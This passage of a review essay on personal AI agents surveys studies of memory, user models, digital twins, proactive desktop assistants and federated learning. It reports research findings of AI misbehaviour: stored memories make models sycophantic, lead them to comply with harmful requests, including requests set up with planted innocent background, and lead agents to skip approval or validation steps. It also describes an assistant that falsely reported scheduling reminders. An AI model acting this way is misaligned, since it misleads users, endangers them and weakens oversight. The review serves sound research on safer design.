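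Some results got worse even though the average improved. On requests for general knowledge, the added history made Lu and colleagues' Qwen model less accurate. Jiang and colleagues found that models did worse on preferences that ran against stereotype, on preferences that had changed, and on telling the user's own tastes from someone else's. A personal model should be most valuable in these cases, since a general model can already guess what a typical project manager wants.

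People also do not always prefer the reply that fits a profile. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), human annotators preferred the answer written with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one written without it in 41.9%. When the researchers told the models to personalise more aggressively, annotators preferred the answer without memory in 49.3% of comparisons.

### Knowing a little and assuming the rest

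Advice is harder to score than a choice between four replies, but it is closer to what Ruth wants from her agent. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) tested five models on 30 requests for advice from each of 10 invented people. One request comes from someone who could earn much more by relocating, which is nearly Ruth's situation. For each request, they listed facts that would make an answer more personal and a few that could change what was safe to recommend, such as a heart condition in someone who wants to train for a marathon.

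In the memory condition, the model received a short summary of true facts about the person, including age, life stage, roles and main health problem. Litvak and Liu compared this with giving the model no personal information. They also tested a form they call a schema, which has six headings: body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Each heading holds either known facts or the word "unknown", which is meant to remind the model of what it has not been told about the person. GPT-5.2 judged the answers without seeing which instructions had produced them.

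Averaged over the five models, the results were as follows.

| Measure | No context | Memory | Empty schema | Schema and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with invented personal facts | 0.3% | 6.5% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Gaps in its knowledge that the model mentions | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Harmful advice | 14.3% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Sycophancy | 15.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Calibration (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
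| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Here the judge recorded it when an answer helped with a risky plan without raising any concern that might have changed the person's mind. "Calibration" usually means that confidence matches accuracy, but Litvak and Liu use it for how well an answer engages with the particular person, by using known facts or asking about missing ones.

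Memory made the advice more personal, more useful and safer. It also made every model more likely to invent facts about the user, with rates rising from 0–1% to 3.7–11.7%. Some increase is unsurprising, since a model that knows nothing about a person has little reason to describe them. Every model also mentioned fewer gaps in its knowledge of the user than it had with no information, even though a short summary omits most of a person's life. In one example, the memory recorded that a 28-year-old woman had occasional chest tightness, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended marathon training to relieve stress and did not mention the symptom. With the schema added, it raised the chest tightness before proposing a plan.

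This is the overconfidence predicted by theory. The empty schema led to less harmful advice than memory did, although it contained no information about the user. An assistant that identifies the information it lacks can be safer than one that has a few facts, provided that it asks the user for that information.

Part of the schema's advantage may come from the end of its prompt, which tells the model to name what is unknown, ask whether it matters and consider the person's long-term wellbeing. The prompts without a schema contain no such instruction. When Litvak and Liu replaced the six headings with meaningless labels such as "slot 1", Claude Sonnet 4 still mentioned 5.6 gaps per answer, against 5.8 with the real headings and 2.6 with no schema. The particular headings therefore seem to matter less than prompting the model to look for gaps, which developers can easily do with a short instruction.

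The schema makes immediate answers slightly less useful because the model uses part of its reply to ask questions. Litvak and Liu therefore ran a second round with Claude Sonnet 4, in which they answered its questions from the profile. Usefulness rose from 3.57 to 3.67 with schema and memory, and fell from 3.72 to 3.61 with memory alone. The final difference of 0.06 is small, but it suggests that answering the questions helped.

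A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, ranked the conditions in the same order on safety but was stricter throughout. Two people compared 50 pairs of answers for calibration and another 50 for the gaps mentioned, and agreed with the main judge 97% of the time. They did not check the ratings of invented facts, harm or sycophancy, so those figures depend only on the models' judgement.

### When the memory is the user's mistake

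The facts in Litvak and Liu's summaries were true, but real conversations also contain users' mistakes, which a memory system may store. Suppose Ruth tells her agent that it is fine to invent a rival job offer when negotiating, and the agent explains why this would be dishonest and risky. A memory system that extracts facts about Ruth might keep only "User considers bluffing a normal part of negotiation", so in later conversations the agent would see her opinion without its own objection.

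In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MIST to measure this effect. They started with 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas on which people broadly agree. For each one, a model invented a plausible misconception that would lead to a wrong answer, and two models acted out a conversation in which the user expressed it. The assistant under test then answered the original question with no context, with the full conversation, or with what a commercial memory system had extracted from it. The score was the share of questions that the assistant had answered correctly without context but now answered with the user's mistake. The answers were multiple-choice, so scoring didn't require a judge.

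When GPT-5.2 could see the full conversation, it adopted the user's mistake on 5.7% of the moral questions. With memories from Mem0, a widely used memory system, it did so on 41.2%, although Mem0 had added only about 47 tokens per question, or a sentence or two. With two other systems, MemOS and Zep, the rates were 34.3% and 18.1%. The effect was much weaker on science questions, where the rate rose from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. A user's moral view seems to count as a reason for a model to choose differently, but a scientific mistake rarely does.

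Several follow-up tests suggest that the extraction step is the main cause. When the assistant in the conversation argued against the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, because Zep tends to keep some of what the assistant said. With Mem0, it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% when the user conceded the point, so the system could record a change of mind, but only if the user stated it.

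How the prompt introduces the stored text also affects sycophancy. On moral questions, the rate was 31.2% with extracted memories under the usual memory prompt, 21.4% with the whole conversation labelled as memory, and 12.6% with the whole conversation unlabelled. The word "memory" may lead models to act on the text that follows.

Bensal and colleagues tried three fixes on Mem0 and checked that each left the system able to recall ordinary facts.

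| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on a separate recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summary of the conversation in place of extracted facts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best, and it was no longer than typical extracted memories, so the improvement came from keeping both sides of the conversation. None of the fixes is ready for use yet. To include the assistant's replies, the researchers had to label them as the user's, and Mem0 then tended to record the mistake and its correction as one person's contradictory opinion. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse over months of use. Lu and colleagues' memory system suggests a better format, in which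 each statement is stored with its evidence, the situations it applies to, and whether the user has since changed or withdrawn it. They did not test this format for sycophancy.

When the invented user held the right view, stored memories also led the assistant to correct a wrong answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The moral figure rests on few questions, since GPT-5.2, for example, got only about 5% of them wrong without help. Whether the user is right or wrong, these models seem to follow what the memory contains and do little to check whether it is true.

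### Why the studies disagree about sycophancy

Memory reduced sycophancy in every model Litvak and Liu tested, and increased it in every model Bensal and colleagues tested. The results are compatible because the studies differ in almost every respect.

| | *The Severance Problem* | *Recalling Too Well* |
|---|---|---|
| What the memory contains | True facts about the user's life | The user's mistaken belief |
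| What the study compares it with | No personal information | The full earlier conversation |
| Task | Open-ended advice | Multiple-choice questions |
| What counts as sycophancy | Helping with a plan without raising a relevant concern | Switching from the right answer to the user's wrong one |

The content of the memory probably matters most. A stored heart condition gives a model a reason to object to a training plan, but if the memory holds only the user's opinion, the model has a reason to agree. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared memory with no memory, as Litvak and Liu did, but stored users' beliefs, as Bensal and colleagues did. Across six models, the average rate of sycophancy was 19.3% without memory and between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, depending on the system. The choice of baseline therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement.

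But even true facts about a user can increase unjustified agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular invented person, and counted only agreement that the facts did not justify. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised unjustified agreement in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that models become more agreeable when a claim fits the information they have about the person making it.

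The same user model could therefore make Ruth's agent franker about travel, because it knows about her migraines, and less willing to disagree with her about her manager, because it has read two years of her complaints. A developer who measured sycophancy on only one kind of question could easily conclude that memory was harmless. Tests with real users' histories are needed to measure how large the effect is in ordinary use.

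### When personal facts make a risky request look reasonable

Personal context can also change how a model interprets a request. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave five models harmful requests with and without accurate, harmless memories from the simulated user's everyday life. The models were more likely to comply when they had the memories, apparently because a hobby, job or worry suggested an innocent reason for the request.

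On this benchmark, called PS-Bench, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of requests without memory and to between 24.5% and 29.3% with it, depending on the memory system. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 9.0% to as much as 30.9%. Across all combinations of model and memory system, the relative increase ranged from 16% to 244%. The models are old by late 2026 standards, so the size of the effect may have changed. An automatic detector decided which answers were harmful.

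The pattern of failures supports the explanation. When the researchers added conversations on a single theme, such as money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to that theme. The amount of memory mattered less than whether it fitted the request. In one small model, memories also shifted the internal representation of harmful requests towards that of harmless ones.

This concerns users' own interests as well as other people's safety. In the self-harm category, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers rose from 5% to between 11% and 17%. The simulated user whose requests became riskiest was a woman who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support. A good friend who knew this would be more careful with her, but the models gave more harmful answers.

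Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by having the agent first look for memories that might excuse a request, then remind itself not to use them that way. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut harmful answers by about 27% on average, roughly back to the level without memory. With one memory system, it also made the agent considerably worse at using ordinary memories.

In Guo and colleagues' main test, nobody was trying to deceive the agent. Zhang and colleagues considered a user who deliberately mentions innocent-sounding background and later makes a harmful request. On their test set, six models complied with an average of 3.1% of harmful requests without memory, and 19% to 23% when a memory system supplied the background.

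They also tested agents that use software tools, where a misplaced memory can affect actions as well as words. Knowing that a user was impatient or liked to save effort could lead an agent to skip a validation check or an approval step in an unrelated professional task. For example, if Ruth complains about slow forms, her agent might stop checking her payments, even though she never asked it to. Models chose unsafe settings in 39% of cases without memory, and the average rose to between 61% and 76% with it.

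The usual way of choosing memories makes such mistakes likely. A memory system converts the request and each stored memory into lists of numbers, $q$ and $v$, and retrieves the memories whose lists are most similar. Similarity of topic does not show that a memory should influence the answer. Zhang and colleagues' solution, MemGate, adds a small neural network that looks at both lists and produces a third, $g$, with values between 0 and 1. The system then ranks memories by

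$$S(q, v) = \frac{q \cdot (v \odot g)}{\|q\|\,\|v \odot g\|},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists item by item. Wherever $g$ is close to 0, that part of the memory no longer counts towards its rank. The network learned from 1,640 examples that paired a suitable memory with an unsuitable one.

The MemGate filter was tested with GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own machine. It reduced the misuse of memories about unrelated parts of life from 27.0% to 3.5% and compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%. Performance on a general memory test improved slightly. At 35 megabytes, the filter could easily run on a phone. But it reorders memories without changing their content, so an unsuitable memory could still get through when there is nothing better to retrieve.

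### Which gaps are worth asking about

An agent that notices what it doesn't know also needs to decide which gaps to fill. Asking Ruth about everything would tire her and add to the private information stored about her. The earlier example of the two vacancies compared the burden of a question with its benefit for a single decision, but an answer can be useful many times. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, using a benchmark called ActiveWebPref.

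Suppose that knowing Ruth prefers an aisle seat improves each flight booking by 0.05, and that asking costs her 0.15 in effort and privacy. An agent that considers only the booking in front of it will never ask, however often she flies. Over four flights, though, the answer is worth 0.20. Wang and colleagues define the value of learning a preference $m$ as

$$V(m) = G_1(m) + G_2(m) + \dots + G_n(m) - C(m),$$

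where $G_k(m)$ is the expected improvement from knowing $m$ in the $k$th of the $n$ tasks still to come, and $C(m)$ is the cost of asking. If every use brings the same gain, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of uses exceeds the cost divided by the gain, which is three in Ruth's case.

Each simulated user in the benchmark has 27 attributes, about half of them hidden at first, and needs help with tasks such as booking travel, shopping and scheduling meetings. The program has access to each user's true preferences, so it can calculate exactly how good a choice was. These are the average results for 180 users over ten tasks.

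| When the agent asks | Questions asked | Benefit from tasks | Benefit minus cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| About everything it may ask | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| When the current task repays the question | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| When future tasks should repay it | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| With perfect knowledge of answers and future tasks | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

Asking about everything led to better choices, but the burden of so many questions left users worse off than asking nothing. Letting a language model pick the facts that seemed most worth knowing was also worse than asking nothing, with a net score of 5.63. This method used about 11 questions per user and uncovered every hidden detail that was irrelevant to all the tasks.

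The agent that looked ahead to later tasks did only slightly better than the one that judged each task separately, and over ten tasks the difference was not statistically significant. The advantage was clearer over 20 tasks. Of the missing preferences worth learning, 34.4% were worth learning only because they would be reused. The agent that looked ahead learned 80.3% of these, compared with 5.1% for the other agent. For users who had such preferences, looking ahead increased net benefit by a statistically significant 0.26.

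However, learning a higher share of preferences is not always better. The agent with perfect knowledge learned only 44.9% of the same preferences, so the new method was still asking too many questions. Predicting which kinds of task a particular user would need next worked no better than assuming that every kind was equally likely, perhaps because the benchmark's tasks were so regular.

Keeping the answers on Ruth's phone could reduce the loss of privacy from answering questions and make a few more of them worthwhile, but it would not reduce the effort of answering. Wang and colleagues also decided themselves how burdensome the questions were, and their simulated users either refused a question or answered it accurately. Such responses are realistic for seat preferences, which Ruth knows and can state in a word, but much less so for her reasons for wanting to leave her job. Her first answer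 about those might be wrong, and being asked might change her mind.

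## Studies with real people: how well rich data captures a person

Unlike the simulated users in those tests, real people can say whether a statement about them is true and whether an offer of help was welcome.

### How a general user model works

Shaikh and colleagues built a system, called a general user model (GUM), that infers statements about a person. It processes each email, notification or screen description in four steps.

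The system audits new information before adding it to the user model. It looks up what it has stored about the user's sharing habits, and a language model then judges whether the user would expect the system to record the new information. The model does this by answering questions based on contextual integrity, the view that privacy means information flowing according to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. For example, a work email about a conference would pass the audit, but not a banking password.

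Next, the propose step writes an explanation of the observation and draws a statement from it. In one of the researchers' examples, a person kept switching between a draft paper and a recipe video, and the system proposed "User periodically views ice cream recipes while writing" with a confidence of 6 out of 10. The retrieve step then searches for older statements on the same subject, favouring recent ones, and a language model labels each as identical, similar or unrelated. Finally, the revise step rewrites statements that overlap. After the same person sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, the system judged the user's concentration from these two incidents, producing "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes" and raising the confidence to 10 out of 10.

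### What 18 inboxes and five screens showed

The 18 people in the email study, most of them from one academic institution, each supplied their last 200 emails. Each person judged ten statements from the full system and ten from each of two simplified versions. The full system scored 76% for accuracy, not significantly different from the simplified versions' 73% and 74%. The retrieve and revise steps therefore did little to improve accuracy, although participants preferred the full system's statements in 62% of comparisons.

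Those steps improved the confidence scores. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. The full system scored 0.17, and a version that revised statements without searching for related ones scored 0.36. But 0.17 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.18 that the system would have received if it had given every statement the same confidence of 76%.

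Most of the remaining error came from underconfidence, meaning statements were true more often than their scores implied. This is the safer mistake for an assistant because it leads to unnecessary questions rather than unwarranted action.

Participants also found errors that confidence scores would not catch. An inbox covers only part of a person's life, and some user models overemphasized one hobby or a recent purchase. One participant's model treated a phishing email as evidence of their interests, with fairly high confidence. Participants flagged seven of the full system's 180 statements as violating their privacy, including two flagged by someone who was surprised to see friends named.

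These results show what a 70-billion-parameter model can infer about a person when it runs on the research team's own data-centre hardware. A system running on a laptop or phone might do worse.

For the five-day trial, Shaikh and colleagues built an assistant called Gumbo on top of the user model. It watched the participant's screen for a day without speaking up, then made suggestions for four days. To decide when to interrupt, it estimated the probability $P$ that the user would value a suggestion, the benefit $B$ of helping, the cost $C_{FP}$ of an unwanted interruption and the cost $C_{FN}$ of staying silent when help was wanted. Interrupting has the higher expected value when

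$$P > \frac{C_{FP}}{B + C_{FP} + C_{FN}}.$$

If a useful suggestion is rated 6 for benefit, and an unneeded interruption and a missed chance to help are each rated 3 for harm, Gumbo should show the suggestion whenever its chance of being useful exceeds 25%. If the interruption's harm is rated 6 instead, the threshold rises to 40%. A language model estimated the probability, the benefit and both harms from what it had inferred about the user, so a mistake in the user model could distort both the suggestion and the decision to show it.

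The five participants judged 79% of a sample of statements accurate. The Brier score, however, was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 Gumbo would have scored by giving every statement a confidence of 50%. Again, the error came from underconfidence. Participants rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One participant received a moving plan that took account of their roommate, budget and moving date, although half of the conversation with the roommate was not in English. Another fifth were promising suggestions that Gumbo failed to execute properly. In one case it reported scheduling reminders, which it had no means of doing.

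Gumbo inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job, the same conclusion Ruth's agent would draw about her from her messages. The participant marked the inference correct but gave it little weight. A person can confirm that a statement is true without agreeing that it should guide a decision.

### Learning when to offer help

Gumbo had to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be, whereas Coco, the desktop assistant described in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), learns from how the user reacts. Every few seconds, a nine-billion-parameter model processes recent screenshots, writes a short note on what the user is doing, infers the immediate goal and decides whether to offer help. Coco's long-term memory uses GUM's method to build statements from these notes. Unlike GUM, Coco ran its whole observing component on a consumer graphics card, the RTX 5090.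 A separate agent carries out the help and can search the memory, so it would also have to run locally for full privacy.

When Coco detects an opportunity to help, it shows a small pop-up. If the user clicks on it, Coco keeps the decision as a good example. If the user dismisses or ignores it, the model writes a corrected decision. Learning from these reactions alone would teach Coco to stay silent, because it can't be rejected if it offers nothing. The model therefore also searches its notes for times when it was silent and the user got stuck, repeated the same operation or asked an AI for help.

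Coco can use these lessons to train an adapter or to rewrite a list of rules in its prompt. The user study used the rules. In one researcher's own week with Coco, the rule on the second day was that a visible "TODO" signals a chance to help. By the fifth day, Coco had learned to help when the researcher was filling in a "TODO" and to stay silent when they were scrolling through the document. Users can check rules like these more easily than adapter weights.

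Shao and colleagues measured progress with F1, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of Coco's offers that the user wanted. Recall is the share of the moments when the user wanted help that Coco caught. F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts welcome offers, $FP$ unwelcome offers and $FN$ missed opportunities. If Coco makes ten offers, Ruth welcomes five, and she has to ask for help on five other occasions, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5.

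Ten people used Coco for a week in their everyday work, and the average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. Six scored zero on the first day because Coco made no suggestions they found helpful, but all six later received helpful ones. This is good evidence that a model on a consumer device can adapt to a person within days. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the study had no comparison group and could count a missed opportunity only if the user asked Coco for help. For example, if Coco makes ten offers a day and Ruth accepts three and asks for help seven times, F1 is 0.30. If the novelty wears off and she stops asking, F1 rises to 0.46 even though Coco's offers haven't changed.

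Shao and colleagues also built a benchmark, OSWorld-Persona, from recordings of 108 computer tasks. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled when each of four invented personas would want help, and people reviewed the positive labels. The table below gives F1 scores for the model used in the user study, before and after it learned rules for each persona. The last column, calculated from the number of positive labels, gives the score of an assistant that offers help at every moment.

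| Persona | Moments when help is wanted | Before learning | After learning | Always offering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Delegates whole sub-tasks | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wants to learn, not be replaced | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Learning more than doubled the average F1 score, and it beat giving the model the exact description that the labels came from (0.39). But nearly all of the gain came from the two personas who often want help, and scores hardly changed for the two who mostly want to be left alone. An assistant that always offered help would have scored almost as well overall. F1 gives no credit for staying silent at the right time, and Coco got worse at this after learning. The share of moments when it offered unneeded help rose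 from about 5% to 25%.

### Whether accepting help measures interests

The user's reaction is probably the best evidence of whether a small offer was well timed, since nobody knows better than Ruth whether a pop-up disturbed her. Her reaction is much weaker evidence for large decisions. Suppose her agent offers to draft an email accepting the job, and she clicks on it. It then offers to compare the travel dates with her migraine records, and she dismisses this because she is late for a meeting. An agent that learns from both reactions will become quicker to draft acceptances and slower to mention her health. Its F1 score would go up because it would predict her clicks more accurately.

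Shaikh and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own system. An accurate user model might help a student cancel meetings with a supervisor and make ice cream instead. The researchers disagreed about whether this would be a failure, and the supervisors among them were more inclined to say it would. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable habits or fit a passing phase, and recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what an agent has learned. Those controls help with mistakes that users notice, but it is much harder to notice a suggestion that the agent has learned not to make.

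### What 500 answers add to a digital twin

An agent that could predict how Ruth would answer a new question would depend less on her clicks. Researchers test this kind of prediction with digital twins, language models that receive detailed information about a real person and are meant to answer as that person would. In *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 2,058 Americans spent about two and a half hours answering 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, finances and background. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to take part in 19 new preregistered studies and compared their answers with their twins' answers on 164 outcomes. The topics ranged from hiring algorithms to sharing news articles.

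| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to 14 facts such as age, income and political party did not significantly improve the twin's accuracy, but it clearly improved correlation. The results differ because the two measures capture different things. Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. Since most people's answers cluster, a twin that always gives a typical answer is seldom far off. Correlation ignores the distance and measures whether the people who score high are the ones whose twins score high.

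Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins that have only demographics might answer 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins that have all the answers might say 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but correctly show which person feels less in control. In the real data for this question, correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.892 to 0.907.

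Correlation better tests whether the data taught the model anything about this particular person, but accuracy is closer to what a personal agent needs when it acts. Ruth gains little if her agent knows that she minds travel more than her colleagues do but misjudges how much. A correlation of 0.197 is also weak, accounting for about 4% of the variation between people.

The twins' errors were also systematic. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. The twins chose more rationally than real people and were less accurate for those with less education or lower incomes. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem. A summary a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well, which is encouraging for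 phones.

### Why other twins look better

Some studies are more favourable. In their original test, Toubia and colleagues gave people the same tasks twice, at least two weeks apart. Participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy, and their twins reached 71.7%, or about 88% of that. However, the test did not include twins given only demographics, which Peng and colleagues showed can do well. It also used well-known experiments, whose results the language model may have seen in training.

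*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did make that comparison. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and the participants also completed surveys and played games for real money. A language model then answered questions that the researchers had held back. The results below are from their revised analysis, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

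| Outcome | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | Same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social attitudes (answers matched) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On social attitudes, the interviews and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between a guess based on demographics and the person's own consistency. This is the best evidence that rich data can capture something individual. An open model with 27 billion parameters reached 69.0% with the same material, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't depend on a frontier model.

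The results probably differ from the mega-study's for several reasons. Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on attitudes, so guessing a typical answer earned nothing if it was wrong, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses. The attitudes were also closer to what participants had already talked about, whereas the mega-study asked about unfamiliar situations. Although Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, a person's views on religion and family still help predict their views on related matters. The two studies agree where people had to act. In the economic games, the interviews and surveys did not improve predictions. Ruth's decision about the job is more like a consequential choice in a new situation than a survey about her values.

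Three further studies from 2026 fit this reading. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Their best results were an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590, far above the mega-study's. But the 183 questions they held back came from the same survey, which covers subjects such as work, family and household equipment, so many of the answers could probably be inferred from the remaining ones. More information improved the results, but with diminishing returns after the most informative three-quarters of the questions.

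Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) returned to the Twin-2K-500 data in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* and found that twins can reproduce the average result of an experiment but reveal little about which people depart from it. Shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would leave the average unchanged, even though each participant would then be matched with someone else's twin. Newer models and richer data improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of real people researchers would need to ask.

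The data in all these studies came from people who sat down to describe themselves, unlike most of what an agent finds on a phone. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models people's social-media posts and had them complete a personality questionnaire as those people. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than with no text, and adding more posts did not systematically reduce the error. Predictions were worst for people with unusually high or low scores, who have the most to gain from an agent that knows them. The study used old models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and current models might learn more from the posts. Still, the result supports the point from assistance games that a few deliberate explanations can be more useful than a long record of behaviour.

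### Real chat histories and sycophancy

A model can use what it has learned about a person to help them or merely to agree with them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American students asked the researchers' chatbot their everyday questions, averaging about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflict, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The stories came from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the teller to be in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

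Each model answered with no context, with a student's full chat history, and with a short memory profile that a language model extracted from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
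| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

In three of the five models, the short profile had a much larger effect than the whole conversation. Bensal and colleagues found the same pattern with invented users. The increases are too large to dismiss as an artefact of simulation, though the instruction to personalise the answer, which came with the profile, may have caused part of them. Some of the effect did not depend on the user, since adding unrelated, machine-written conversations of the same length raised sycophancy by 9 points in Gemini and 15 in Llama.

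GPT-5.1's result shows that the increase is not inevitable. What made the difference is less clear, and the model still sided with the user in 41% of cases without any context. The models are also at least a year older than the current ones.

For political explanations, the students rated how closely each answer reflected their views. A chat history made no significant difference on its own. But the more accurately a model inferred a student's politics, the more its explanations mirrored them, by up to half a point on a four-point scale. For the personal conflicts, how accurately the model captured a student's personality made no significant difference.

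This study used students' real histories, but the dilemmas were not their own, so nothing in a student's profile could show that they had behaved badly towards a roommate, as Ruth's messages might. GPT-4o also scored the answers, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges on 81.5% of a sample.

### What a few people and a few weeks leave unknown

The largest trial to vary personal context in advice suggests that some effects attributed to personalisation come from repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had a summary of a survey they had filled in, or one with no personal information. Participants talked to it about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. Changes in how close they felt to the AI, and in how competent and useful they found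 it, came mostly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Personalisation did affect their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. Without a group that had no personalisation, the researchers could easily have credited the memory with changes that would have happened anyway, and the weeks with Gumbo and Coco had no such group.

Small studies can also miss serious harms. If an agent badly misled one user in 20, a trial with five people would have a 77% chance of including no one who was misled. The chance would be 60% with Coco's ten participants and still 14% with Jain and colleagues' 38 students. The people who volunteer are also unusual. Gumbo's participants knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said of the software, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." Others forgot within days that it was monitoring them,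 so wariness may not last.

A week is long enough to learn when someone likes to be interrupted, but too short to find out whether a user model keeps up as the person changes or holds them to their old preferences, as theory warns it might. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long trial of chatbots that sought a relationship with the user, shows why the length matters. The chatbots improved people's mood in the moment, but the effect faded and there was no lasting benefit to wellbeing. Personalisation made no difference to wellbeing.

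Even general wellbeing is only a rough guide to whether an agent served someone's interests in a particular decision. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they regretted what they had told the AI, not whether they regretted acting on its advice. In an experiment that Akbulut and colleagues cite, participants reported following an AI's suggestions about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. To learn whether personal context improves these decisions, researchers would have to give it to the agents of a random half of the participants, wait until the consequences were clear, and ask everyone whether they would make the same choice again. Few people change jobs in a given month, so a trial that covered decisions like Ruth's would need thousands of participants and at least a year.

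## Engineering measurements: learning on one device and across many

A developer who wanted to learn from thousands of people like Ruth would normally copy their data to one place. With federated learning, each phone instead trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model. This protects the data to a degree engineers can measure, but it also limits how much information the shared model can contain about any one person.

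### How many phones train one model

McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced the standard method, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). At the start of each round, a server sends the model's current weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to a random sample of phones. Each phone adjusts the weights to fit its own examples, often passing through them several times, and returns the result. The server then takes an average:

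$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}.$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the weights from phone $k$, $n_k$ is the number of examples on that phone, and $n$ is the total across all phones in that round. The next round starts from the average.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which sets how formal its draft emails are. Ruth's phone holds 100 emails, and a weight of 0.2 suits her best. A colleague's phone holds 300, and 0.6 suits him best. If each phone trains until it reaches its own best value, the server computes

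$$\frac{100}{400}\times 0.2 + \frac{300}{400}\times 0.6 = 0.5.$$

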